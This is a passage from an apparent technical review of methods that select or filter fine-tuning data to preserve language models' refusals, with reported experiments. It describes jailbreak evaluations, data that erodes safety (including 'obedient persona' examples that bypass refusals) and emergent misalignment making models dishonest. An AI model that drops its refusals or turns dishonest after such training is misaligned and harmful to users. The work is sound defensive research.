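At the highest learning rate, the usual kind of estimate was barely related to the true effect. Modelling the optimiser correctly helped a lot, but the ranking was still poor unless the learning rate was tiny. In small image classifiers, the estimates were much better for examples used near the end of training, since errors had fewer steps to accumulate.

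This suggests choosing examples during training. At each step, the method draws a batch of candidates, estimates their effect a few steps ahead, and trains only on the best. In all four of Deng and colleagues' settings, looking a few steps ahead did at least as well as first scoring every example over a complete run. They measured image errors and how well a language model predicted text, so it is unknown whether the same holds for refusals.

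Such tests are rare for large models because each example needs its own retraining run. *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes a similar check of only 50 training sequences on a 7-billion-parameter model. For most language models, researchers instead check whether the selected subset improves performance on a task, as *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) points out. But a subset can improve performance for reasons that have little to do with the accuracy of the influence scores.

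One such reason is answer format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks so that each could be answered in seven formats, such as true or false, a letter, or structured text. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after correction for noise, while gradients from the same questions in different formats had a similarity near zero. LESS showed this bias too. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, it selected examples with letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the pool.

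Kim and colleagues did not test refusals, but refusals also have a recognisable format. A gradient-based score might favour any response that begins with an apology and mentions the law, regardless of the harm involved. Shared wording may also partly explain why the gradients of different refusals overlapped so much in *Safety at One Shot*.

Adding up individual scores also ignores redundancy, since two copies of the same refusal get equal scores.

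### A rare case hidden in the average

Most influence methods average the gradients of all target examples into one direction, then rank the candidates against it. Averaging can hide a failure even when every influence score is exact.

Suppose a developer has 20 target prompts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the model has only two parameters. Nineteen prompts concern common kinds of fraud and have the gradient $(1,0)$. One concerns poisoning and has the gradient $(0,1)$. The average is

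$$\frac{19\,(1,0) + (0,1)}{20} = (0.95,\ 0.05).$$

The table scores four candidates by their dot product with this average.

| Candidate | Gradient | Effect on a fraud prompt | Effect on the poisoning prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2.85 |
| B | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 0.15 |
| C | (3, −3) | 3 | −3 | 2.70 |
| D | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |

B is the only candidate that helps with poisoning, but it ranks last, below even D, which barely helps with anything. C ranks second, although it would make the model worse on the poisoning prompt. With a budget of two, the developer would train on A and C, and the model would get worse on poisoning.

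Using cosine similarity does not help, because B points almost at right angles to the average. A more accurate Hessian would not reliably help either, because averaging causes the problem. A test with the same proportions as the target set would probably not reveal it, because a model that refused every fraud prompt and answered every poisoning prompt would have an attack success rate of only 5%.

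Scoring each candidate separately for every target would show B's value, as the two middle columns of the table do. But the developer would still need a selection policy that uses these scores.

### Safety examples chosen against a simulated attack

*Pharmacist*, the method of Liu and colleagues, chooses safety examples for a model that will later go through fine-tuning on partly harmful data. It learns a weight for every safety example by solving a two-level problem:

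$$\min_{w}\ f\big(\theta^*(w) - \alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big), \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \gamma_i(w)\, g_i(\theta), \qquad \gamma_i(w) = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

The inner problem trains the model on the safety examples, weighting the loss $g_i$ on example $i$ by $\gamma_i$. The outer problem simulates an attack by taking one training step of size $\alpha$ that reduces $h$, the loss on harmful responses, and then measures $f$, the loss on safe responses. Liu and colleagues used 200 requests for the outer problem, each with a safe response for $f$ and a harmful one for $h$. A safety example gets a high weight if training on it keeps the safe responses likely after the attack. In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also learned a ranking through two-level optimisation, but for task data.

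Solving the problem exactly would require a full training run for every change in the weights. Liu and colleagues replace the inner training with one gradient step and treat the second derivatives as a constant. With these shortcuts, each update changes the weight of example $i$ in proportion to

$$\gamma_i\,(d_i - \bar d),$$

where $d_i$ is the dot product between the example's gradient and the gradient of $f$ after the attack, and $\bar d$ is the weighted average of these dot products. *Pharmacist* is therefore a close relative of TracIn, with a target gradient taken from a model that has just moved towards harmful behaviour. It also has the same problem with averages, since a harm that appears in only one of the 200 requests has little effect on the final weights.

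In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues selected 5,000 of the 11,604 examples in a BeaverTails safety set and trained Llama 2 7B on them. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics, of which up to 30% were harmful. They also tested TaskVary, an earlier method that selects the safety examples least similar to the user's task data. The table gives the harmful scores and their averages over five mixtures.

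| Safety examples | No harmful task data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,604 | 57.5% | 62.5% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| 5,000 random | 59.7% | 65.1% | 68.7% | 65.1% |
| 5,000 from TaskVary | 76.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| 5,000 from *Pharmacist* | 55.7% | 61.3% | 65.6% | 61.6% |

*Pharmacist* beat random selection by 3.5 points on average and matched the full set, but every model in the table was unsafe. The model trained on the *Pharmacist* subset responded unsafely to more than half of the harmful requests, even after fine-tuning on only harmless mathematics.

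Switching from the BeaverTails set to the 5,018 refusals mentioned earlier would have helped a developer far more than selecting carefully from BeaverTails. With 2,500 of those refusals, the average harmful score was 25.9% for *Pharmacist* and 29.5% for random selection, compared with 25.9% for all 5,018.

TaskVary did much worse than random selection on BeaverTails and about the same on the refusals. It also assumes that the developer knows the user's task in advance. Safety examples that are very different from the task data may be the wrong ones to keep, since such examples gave poor protection in the SPARD experiments.

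*Pharmacist*'s advantage over random selection is less secure than it appears in the main table. With 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 61.3% at the chosen attack size, $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 65.1% for random selection. At attack sizes of 0.01, 0.5 and 5, its scores were 65.6%, 65.9% and 66.3%, all worse than random selection. With 100, 200 and 500 validation requests, its scores were 63.8%, 61.3% and 63.3%. Such an irregular pattern looks more like chance than a real optimum, and the differences are about as large as the gain over random selection.

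On other models, *Pharmacist* again beat random selection but not the full set. Qwen2.5 7B had a harmful score of 57.6% with the selected subset, 61.6% with a random one and 54.1% with all the examples. For Gemma 2 9B, the scores were 61.0%, 63.7% and 60.4%.

Selection also took longer than training on everything, 3.87 hours compared with 3.01. Training on the subset took 1.29 hours, so each run saved about 1.7 hours, and it took three runs to make up the time spent on selection. With T-Vaccine, which takes 7.27 hours on the full set and 3.08 on the subset, one run would be enough. But a random subset saves practically the same training time without the selection step, so the only reason to use *Pharmacist* is the few points of extra safety.

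Liu and colleagues treat selection as a one-time step because other developers can download the chosen subset and use it on other models. Their comparison of models doesn't test whether a subset chosen for one model works on another, because they repeated the selection for each model.

### Giving some targets more weight

Averaging treats every target example as equally important. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, change the weights using pairs of responses to each target request $q$, a desired one $y_q^+$ and an undesired one $y_q^-$. They first compute how strongly the model already prefers the desired response:

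$$\pi_q = \frac{\bar p(y_q^+ \mid q)}{\bar p(y_q^+ \mid q) + \bar p(y_q^- \mid q)},$$

where $\bar p$ is the probability of a response, adjusted for length. The target direction and the score of a candidate $z$ are then

$$g_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q\big(\bar g_{q,y_q^+} - \bar g_{q,y_q^-}\big), \qquad s(z) = g_z^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the set of target requests, $g_z$ is the candidate's gradient, and $\bar g$ is the gradient for a target response, again adjusted for length. Without the factor $\pi_q$, the formula is the classical influence score with an ordinary average.

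The factor gives the most weight to targets that the model already handles well, on the theory that training can strengthen those behaviours more easily. This would make the problem with rare prompts worse. Suppose the model's preference for the desired response is 0.9 on each of the 19 fraud prompts and 0.1 on the poisoning prompt, and the Hessian has no effect. If the gradients in the example stand for the differences between paired responses, the target direction becomes

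$$(0.95 \times 0.9,\ 0.05 \times 0.1) = (0.855,\ 0.005).$$

A now scores 2.565 and B scores 0.015. The ratio between them rises from 19 to 171 because the model does badly on the one prompt that B would improve. By contrast, DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model gets wrong.

Lin and colleagues prove that, for a small update, their direction increases a reward, the average of $-\log(1-\pi_q)$, at least as much as equal weighting does. But this reward increases more when a preference that is already strong is strengthened further. Raising a preference from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.3 to the reward for that target, while raising one from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 0.6. A safety developer would probably care more about the second change.

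The first set of *PRISM* experiments tested general ability rather than safety. *PRISM* selected 5% of about 270,000 general instruction examples, and the results are averages of three runs. The gains were clearest on a multilingual question-answering test. Llama 2 13B's answers were exact matches for 41.8% of the questions after training on the *PRISM* subset, compared with 35.0% for LESS and 30.7% for random selection. On MMLU, *PRISM* did worse than random selection for two of the four models.

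Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 4B to judge whether AI agents' actions were safe. They used *PRISM* to select subsets containing 20% to 80% of a private pool of about 2,000 examples. Training on each of these subsets gave better results than training on the full pool, and the 40% subset gave the best results.

The second set of experiments used *PRISM* to find and remove harmful training examples. The training data mixed correct answers with insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice. Training on such flawed examples can make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Lin and colleagues trained a model on the mixture, found test questions where its behaviour had worsened, and paired its responses from before and after training. They used these pairs to rank the training examples, removed those that seemed most harmful, and retrained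 the original model on the rest.

The table gives dishonesty rates averaged over 20 combinations of model, data type and share of harmful examples, and separately over the five in which half of the examples were harmful. IF-Guide is another influence method.

| Examples removed | All 20 combinations | Half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| Random | 56.9% | 63.0% |
| Chosen by LESS | 57.2% | 64.7% |
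| Chosen by IF-Guide | 55.2% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by *PRISM* | 53.1% | 59.7% |

Each result comes from a single run, and removing random examples sometimes changed the rate by about five points in either direction. But *PRISM* led to less dishonesty than no removal in all 20 combinations, and did better than random removal in 19 and tied in the other, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Its advantage over IF-Guide is small when half of the data is harmful.

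Training on the unfiltered mixture often did little damage for filtering to repair. In nine of the 20 combinations, it left the model less dishonest than before training, presumably because the correct answers helped. The target pairs came from the same benchmark that measured the result, so filtering may reduce other kinds of dishonesty less.

The rankings themselves were only moderately accurate. For a randomly chosen pair of one harmful and one correct example, *PRISM* gave the harmful one the higher risk score about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. LESS was below 50% in every combination, so it tended to rank correct examples as more harmful than the harmful ones.

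The weighting may be less of a problem for removal than for selection. In removal, it seems to emphasise the questions on which the model most strongly prefers the bad response, which are the ones a developer would most want to fix. Lin and colleagues found that the ranking was worse without the weights in all eight combinations they checked. However, they warn that badly chosen targets could cause *PRISM* to exclude useful minority patterns.

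### Undoing a few examples without retraining

Removing examples from the training set normally means retraining the model. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Fine-Tuned LLMs via Regularized Subset Selection*, Shubham, Sharma and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining by partly undoing the effect of selected examples on the finished model. They look for training examples responsible for untruthful answers, stereotypes and poor moral judgements, then choose a small, varied subset of them.

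To keep the subset varied, they use a determinantal point process, which gives a subset $Y$ a probability proportional to the determinant $\det(L_Y)$. As in DOG-DPO, the determinant shrinks when examples resemble one another. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) describes the likely subsets as those whose feature vectors span a large volume. Variety matters because the examples with the highest influence may all be versions of one mistake. Undoing ten of them would push the model in nearly the same direction ten times and leave its other mistakes uncorrected.

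The repair uses gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the chosen examples, where training had lowered it. The classical formula suggests a suitable step. Since removing an example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, removing a subset $S$ would move the parameters to approximately

$$\theta^* + \frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\sum_{z \in S}\nabla L(z;\theta^*).$$

Shubham and colleagues base their update on the proximal Bregman response function, a variant that does not require the model to have reached a minimum. It balances the change in loss on the chosen examples against changes in the model's other outputs and its parameters.

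The repair improved measures of trustworthiness by up to 21%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 1%. *Trust, But Attribute*, an earlier version of the work, reports improvements of up to 19% and repairs that take seconds, which would be much faster than retraining. Both improvement figures are best cases. The trustworthiness measures don't cover refusals of harmful requests, and a model can get worse at a particular task while its perplexity stays similar.

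### Cheaper scores from smaller models

Another way to reduce computation is to score the examples with a smaller model, called a proxy. A developer could use an existing model from the same family, but a ranking based on its gradients may differ from the target model's. Chen and colleagues instead build a proxy, called IProX, by compressing the target model.

Their method replaces each weight matrix $W$ with the product of two thinner matrices. Ordinary compression keeps the new matrix $\widehat W$ as close as possible to $W$. In a small test network, this preserved the loss fairly well but quickly spoiled the ranking of examples by influence. IProX therefore minimises a weighted error,

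$$\big\lVert C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W - \widehat W)\,C_h^{1/2} \big\rVert_F^2,$$

where $C_h$ describes the typical inputs to the layer and $C_\delta$ the typical gradients coming back from the loss. Errors count for more where the inputs are large or the loss is sensitive, which is where they would change influence scores most. Short further training then brings the proxy's gradients and outputs closer to those of the original model.

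The next table shows how Llama 3.2 3B performed after training on the top 5% of a general instruction dataset, ranked by TracIn scores from different models. Performance is an average over three general benchmarks.

| Model that scored the data | Parameters | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B itself | 3 billion | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 47.4 |
| IProX, light compression | 2.5 billion | 49.0 |
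| IProX, heavy compression | 1.3 billion | 47.5 |

Scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 with the ready-made 1B model, and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy. IProX therefore roughly halved the time, but its heavily compressed proxy was barely better than the ready-made model. For Qwen3 4B, data chosen with a lightly compressed proxy gave better results than data chosen with the model itself (65.3 against 64.7), another sign that a more faithful influence score does not always produce a better subset. The main comparison has no random baseline, so it does not show how much any of the scores helped.

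Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STAFF*, use a small model for most of the scoring and the large model for a quick check. They fine-tune the small model on the task data and score each example by the size of its gradient, $\lVert\nabla L(z)\rVert$. After dividing the range of scores into equal intervals, they draw a few examples from each interval and score those with the large model too. For interval $i$, they compute

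$$V_i = \frac{\text{sum of the large model's scores}}{\text{sum of the small model's scores}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means these examples matter more for the large model than estimated from the small one, so the interval gets more of the budget. If 1,000 places remain for ten intervals, an equal share is 100, and a ratio of 1.5 raises it to 150. The method then draws that many examples from the interval at random.

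In a translation task with 90% of the data removed, *STAFF* took 3.5 hours to select a subset for Gemma 7B, while the two best alternatives took 8.9 and 11.8 hours. The model trained on its subset also scored higher on a measure of overlap with the reference translations, at 55.9 compared with 54.1 and 51.4.

Gradient size measures how much an example would change the model but not whether the change would be good. In the example with fraud and poisoning, A and B both score 3, so this method would not rank B last. But an example with the gradient $(-3,0)$, which would make the model worse on fraud, also scores 3. This problem matters more for a safety set that may contain harmful responses than for a clean translation dataset.

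Neither IProX nor *STAFF* reports evidence from safety data. A small proxy model could mislead selection on such data because it may answer disguised requests that the larger model refuses, or miss a harm that the larger model would recognise and explain. *STAFF*'s check could correct for an average difference between the models within a range of scores, but it would probably miss a difference that affects only one rare kind of harm.

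## Removing task examples that weaken safety

Instead of adding safety examples to a task set, a developer can remove the task examples that weaken safety the most, but these usually look harmless.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

*DataShield* fine-tuned safety-trained models on 10,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. It then tested them on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 11.0% to 61.8%.

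The model might have stopped recognising harmful requests, or recognised them and answered anyway. To distinguish these possibilities, *DataShield* defined two directions in the model's activations. The harm direction is the difference between the average activations for harmless and harmful requests. The compliance direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests. In the middle layers the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a model's activations can shift along one without shifting along the other.

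After Llama 3 8B was trained on harmless data, its activations for harmful requests moved much further along the compliance direction than along the harm direction. Harmful and harmless requests also remained easy to tell apart. The model could therefore probably still detect harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them. This fits the success of one-example repair. But the evidence comes from one model, and *DataShield* did not test whether moving the activations back would restore the refusals.

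Ordinary instruction data could easily weaken safety, because almost every example shows a request followed by help. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model with the original model and a deliberately unsafe one, token by token. The largest shifts towards the unsafe model came in the first few tokens, where openings that accept the request replaced ones such as "I cannot".

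### Damage from a small part of the data

Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety far more than others. Reddy and colleagues report that He, Xia and Henderson showed this in 2024 by selecting 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals. Fine-tuning on these examples raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Removing a minority of the data might therefore prevent much of the damage. But a content filter would have little to detect, because the selected examples contained nothing harmful and many were lists or mathematics questions. Ranking data by quality does not by itself remove such examples either, since a clear and helpful answer can still make a model more compliant.

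In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) rank task examples by risk using a method called LARF. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 3.5% on HarmBench before fine-tuning and 18.5% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples. The rate was 0% after training on the 1,000 lowest-risk examples and 39% after training on the 1,000 highest-risk ones.

These differences exaggerate what a filter can achieve. Developers would normally use one to remove a fifth of a task set and keep the rest, which is much harder than picking the safest 1,000 of 52,000 examples. The lowest-risk answers were also very short, averaging 48 tokens against 138 for the whole dataset, so they may have been poor training data for many tasks.

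### Learning a ranking from a safe set

SEAL, the method of Shen and colleagues, learns a weight for each task example by solving a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega); z_i^{\text{safe}}\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_j).$$

The inner problem is to train a model on the $N$ task examples, with weight $\sigma_j$ on example $j$. The outer problem is to choose the weights so that the trained model also fits $M$ examples from a safe dataset. The full algorithm trains one model on both datasets and another on only the task set. If the first model fits a task example much worse than the second does, that example probably conflicts with the safe data, so the algorithm lowers its weight.

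Most of the experiments used a version that omits the task-only model and takes less compute. It gives less weight to examples on which the remaining model has higher loss, so examples that are merely difficult can also lose weight.

The main task set combined 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations. SEAL removed 20% of the data, about the same share as the unsafe conversations. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the responses of Llama 3 8B trained on the filtered data to those of a model trained on all the data 69.3% of the time. When data was removed at random instead, the figure was 56.3%.

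This test was fairly easy because the safe dataset also consisted of SlimOrca instructions, so SEAL could do well just by learning to distinguish SlimOrca from the unsafe conversations. When Shen and colleagues used only harmless task data and removed 10% of it, GPT-4 preferred the SEAL model on 52.6% of the harmful requests and the random-removal model on 53.5%. SEAL did slightly better on another safety test, but the overall gain was small.

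SEAL also had no advantage when the subset was much smaller. With only 20% of the mixed data kept, random selection improved the safety win rate on another model by 15.2 points, and SEAL by 14.2 to 14.5. A random fifth contains about the same proportion of unsafe conversations as the full set, so the improvement from random selection must have come from training on less data.

### Measuring shifts in internal representations

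LARF and *DataShield* avoid training a ranking model by comparing each task example with known refusals and harmful answers inside the model.

LARF first looks for the layer that matters most for refusals. It strengthens or weakens each layer's weights by 10% or 20%, then counts refusals on 110 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as questions about how to "kill time". The layer with the largest change is the one it uses, which is the 13th in Llama 3 8B. LARF then averages that layer's final-token activations over 100 harmful answers and over 100 refusals, giving $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$. A task example with activation $r$ gets the score

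$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}}).$$

This is close to the refusal signal in *DataRx*, with the sign reversed and a single layer instead of an average over all layers.

Li and colleagues tested LARF on three task sets of 10,000 examples each, covering code, medicine and mathematics. They removed 20% of each set and compared the result with the average of three random removals. The table gives attack success on DirectHarm4.

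| Task data | Llama 3 8B, random | Llama 3 8B, LARF | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, LARF | Qwen2.5 7B, random | Qwen2.5 7B, LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28.0% | 22.0% | 14.5% | 10.3% | 37.5% | 31.5% |
| Medicine | 29.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 25.8% | 20.5% |
| Mathematics | 18.8% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 26.3% | 25.5% |

LARF lowered attack success by 2.7 points on average. It clearly helped with code but hardly at all with mathematics. Task scores stayed within 0.7 points of those after random removal. On medical data, LARF lowered attack success by six points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by less than one point for two other large models.

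*DataShield* uses the compliance direction instead. If $v$ is that direction at a chosen layer and $h(x,y)$ is the average activation over a response $y$ to request $x$, the score is

$$\text{score} = \big(h(x, y^{\text{target}}) - h(x, y^{\text{own}})\big)\cdot v.$$

A high score means that the response in the task set is more compliant than the model's own response. Generating a response to every request would be slow, so the method replaces $h(x,y^{\text{own}})$ with the activation at the last token of the request. To check this shortcut, *DataShield* compared average scores for several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant their responses were, and found correlations above 0.9. But these correlations are between dataset averages, including datasets made of obvious refusals and acceptances, so they are weak evidence of how well the score ranks individual responses within an ordinary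 dataset.

When *DataShield* removed the riskiest 20% of the Alpaca examples, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 for Llama 3.1 8B was 32.5%, compared with 61.8% without filtering, 39.5% with LARF and 42.5% with SEAL. The comparison didn't include removing examples at random, but the smaller dataset is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Training on just 1,000 random Alpaca examples, a tenth of the full task set, still resulted in a 26.3% attack success rate, so cutting the set from 10,000 to 8,000 would probably not halve the damage. The comparison also lacks task scores, so the effect of removing those examples on task performance is unknown.

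The comparisons with SEAL are less reliable. Li and colleagues report the same attack success rates on every test for models trained on SEAL's 1,000 highest-risk examples and its 1,000 lowest-risk examples. At least one set of figures is probably wrong. In *DataShield*, two rows of results for Dolly, another instruction dataset, are identical for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, so the Alpaca results are more reliable.

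### Estimating the effect on refusals

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each task example would reduce the model's tendency to refuse. Like the influence methods described earlier, it uses gradients instead of retraining the model without each example in turn.

They need a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters. They give the model a harmful request and take the difference between its scores for two possible first words:

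$$S = \text{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"}).$$

"I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", and "Sure" usually begins an answer. The risk score of a task example $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_0)\big)\cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $g$ stands for the optimiser's adjustment of the gradient. A positive score means that training on the example pushes "Sure" up relative to "I".

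A single harmful request is enough to compute the scores. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between scores from one request and the average scores from nine others. If the scores seem to form two groups, the method sets the removal threshold between them; otherwise, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the retrained model fails a safety or task test, the method adjusts the threshold and repeats the process.

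In the main experiment, the task set was 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 openly harmful examples. Attack success for Llama 3.1 8B was 98% without filtering and 1% with GradShield, while the summarising score stayed at 0.53. A harder version replaced the harmful examples with 100 that train the model to adopt an obedient persona but contain no openly harmful answers. Attack success was 75% without filtering, 53% with Llama Guard, and 1% with GradShield. With 100 added safety examples and no filtering, it was 8%.

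These results are impressive, but the damaging examples came from a separate dataset and differed clearly from the summaries, which makes them easier to find than the riskiest answers in a dataset of ordinary instructions. There was also no control that removed examples at random, although removing a small random share would have left most of the damaging ones in place. GradShield filters only when the fine-tuned model fails a safety test, so damage that the test misses will not trigger filtering.

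### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy and colleagues applied gradient filtering to a whole general training set, Tulu 3, in October 2026. They used gradients from only the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, and compressed each layer's gradient into two short vectors, $u$ and $v$, with 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example $z$ and an unsafe response $t$ is

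$$s(z,t) = \sum_{\ell}\big(u_\ell^{z}\cdot u_\ell^{t}\big)\big(v_\ell^{z}\cdot v_\ell^{t}\big),$$

summed over the layers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

The targets were 43,469 unsafe responses from an existing safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues grouped them into clusters because averaging them all into one direction can hide a rare kind of harm. They then compared each training example with the cluster most similar to it and removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores.

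They compared this filter with random removal, with an AI judge that graded examples for unsafe content, and with the method of He and colleagues. The table gives attack success for GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
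| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| 20% removed at random | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by AI judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% removed by gradient similarity | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The new filter did best on all four models. The paper's reported reduction of up to 22% is Qwen's relative drop from 47.7% to 37.0%, which is about 11 percentage points. For the largest model, removing examples at random accounted for two of the 4.7 points gained. The filter also did best against a multi-turn attack that starts with innocent questions, but all four models still failed on more than a third of the requests.

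Removing more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell to 33.7% with 10% of the data removed and 30.3% with 20% removed, but was back at 39.0% with 40% removed. With the AI judge as the filter, the lowest attack success was 35.0%, with 10% removed. As more data was removed, both filters probably began to remove examples that supported safety.

The gradient filter removed some safety data. It removed 39% of Tulu 3's examples from WildJailbreak and 41% of those from WildGuardMix, about twice its overall rate. One removed example was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. The filter's score compares examples only with unsafe responses, so it may partly detect a harmful subject even when the response is a refusal. The score from He and colleagues also subtracts similarity to safe responses, which should protect refusals, but it did worse overall. A developer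 could exclude known safety examples from filtering, although Reddy and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Removing tokens instead of examples

TOSS, the method of Li, Liu and colleagues, keeps every example but ignores selected tokens during training. It first trains two reference models, one on harmful answers and one on good examples of the task. The score of a token is the difference between its losses under these models:

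$$\text{score}(y_j) = -\log P_{\text{task}}(y_j) + \log P_{\text{harmful}}(y_j).$$

Suppose an answer begins with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.8 under the harmful model and 0.1 under the task model. Its score is $\log(0.8/0.1) \approx 2.1$. If a technical term later in the answer has a probability of 0.05 under the harmful model and 0.3 under the task model, its score is about −1.8. TOSS ranks the tokens of the whole dataset together and excludes a chosen share of the highest-scoring ones from the loss. The excluded tokens stay in the text as context, but the model does not learn to produce them.

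A simpler rule would be to ignore the first few tokens of every answer. When Li and colleagues ignored the first five, safety improved but performance on ordinary instructions fell. Some risky tokens also came later, including the word "crime". This example shows a possible drawback of TOSS, since a model for legal advice has to learn to use such words.

Li and colleagues report that their method achieves better safety and task performance than selecting whole examples, at several proportions of harmful data. A progressive version, TOSS-Pro, repeatedly updates the harmful reference model with the highest-scoring examples. Both versions require the developer to train a deliberately unsafe model and then store it securely or delete it.

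### Comparing the filters

The table gives one result for each method that removes whole examples. The safety figures are attack success rates, except for SEAL's, which are win rates on harmful requests, where higher is better. The first task score in the last column comes from random removal if the paper tested it, and otherwise from training on all the data.

| Filter | Model and task data | Share removed | Original model | All data | Random removal | Filtered | Task score, control → filtered |
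|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Llama 3 8B, instructions and unsafe conversations | 20% | not reported | 50.0% (by definition) | 56.3% | 69.3% | 50.8% → 53.9% (win rate) |
| LARF | Llama 3.1 8B, code | 20% | not reported | not reported | 14.5% | 10.3% | 62.5% → 62.8% |
| DataShield | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 20% | 11.0% | 61.8% | not tested | 32.5% | not reported |
| GradShield | Llama 3.1 8B, summaries and harmful examples | set automatically | 4% | 98% | not tested | 1% | 0.53 → 0.53 |
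| Gradient similarity | Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 20% | not reported | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% | 68.3% → 67.5% (mathematics) |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, even though four of the five use the same model. *DataShield* counts responses that Llama Guard judges harmful. The LARF figures include only responses that received GPT-4o's worst mark, and Hu and colleagues count every response without a standard refusal phrase. Reddy and colleagues used optimised attacks, while the other studies mostly made harmful requests openly.

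The LARF experiments on task data also fine-tuned only two kinds of weight matrix in each layer, while *DataShield* fine-tuned seven. Smaller changes to the model probably do less damage, which leaves less for a filter to prevent. The baseline scores of the original Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 also look swapped between the two papers. On HarmBench, one paper reports 9.5% for Llama 3 and 3.5% for Llama 3.1, and the other reports the reverse.

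LARF and gradient similarity have the most useful evidence for ordinary task data, because both papers compared the filter with removing the same number of examples at random and also measured task performance. The advantage over random removal ranged from zero to 15 points. A developer should therefore expect a filter to reduce the loss of safety but not prevent it.

### The data that filters remove

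A filter can weaken a model on the kinds of answer it removes most often. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked as highest-risk, between 516 and 872 had list-style answers, depending on the model, compared with 276 in an average 1,000. The highest-risk examples also had longer answers, averaging about 350 tokens compared with 138. In Dolly, *DataShield* flagged brainstorming and open questions more often than classification or questions about a supplied text. Filtering could therefore remove many of the best examples for training an assistant to write detailed plans, and scores for code, mathematics or medical questions might not reflect the loss.

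Some flagged examples could do some harm, such as a Dolly answer that explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a light bulb to skip school. Another flagged Dolly answer, about the joys and frustrations of being a parent, has no obvious connection with safety.

The methods give different results for mathematics and length. He et al. found many mathematics questions among the riskiest examples, but the gradient filter on Tulu 3 removed between 8% and 19% of the examples in three mathematics subsets, all below its overall rate of 20%. Within these subsets, it removed more simple word problems and failed attempts to run code, and kept more algebra. In six of eleven major subsets, the examples it removed were clearly shorter than those it kept, whereas LARF tended to remove long ones. The gradient filter also removed more English than non-English conversations. Reddy et al. suggest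 that short, direct answers might reinforce immediate compliance, but stress that these patterns are correlations.

The little evidence so far gives no sign that filters remove medical examples disproportionately. Tulu 3 has no separate medical subset whose removal rate could be calculated. After Tulu 3 was filtered, accuracy on medical exam questions stayed within a point of the unfiltered result for two models and rose by about 0.5 and three points for the others. LARF changed accuracy on its medical task by no more than half a point compared with random removal. These tests ask for short answers, so they would not detect a loss of skill at writing longer medical advice.

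### Using scores from another model

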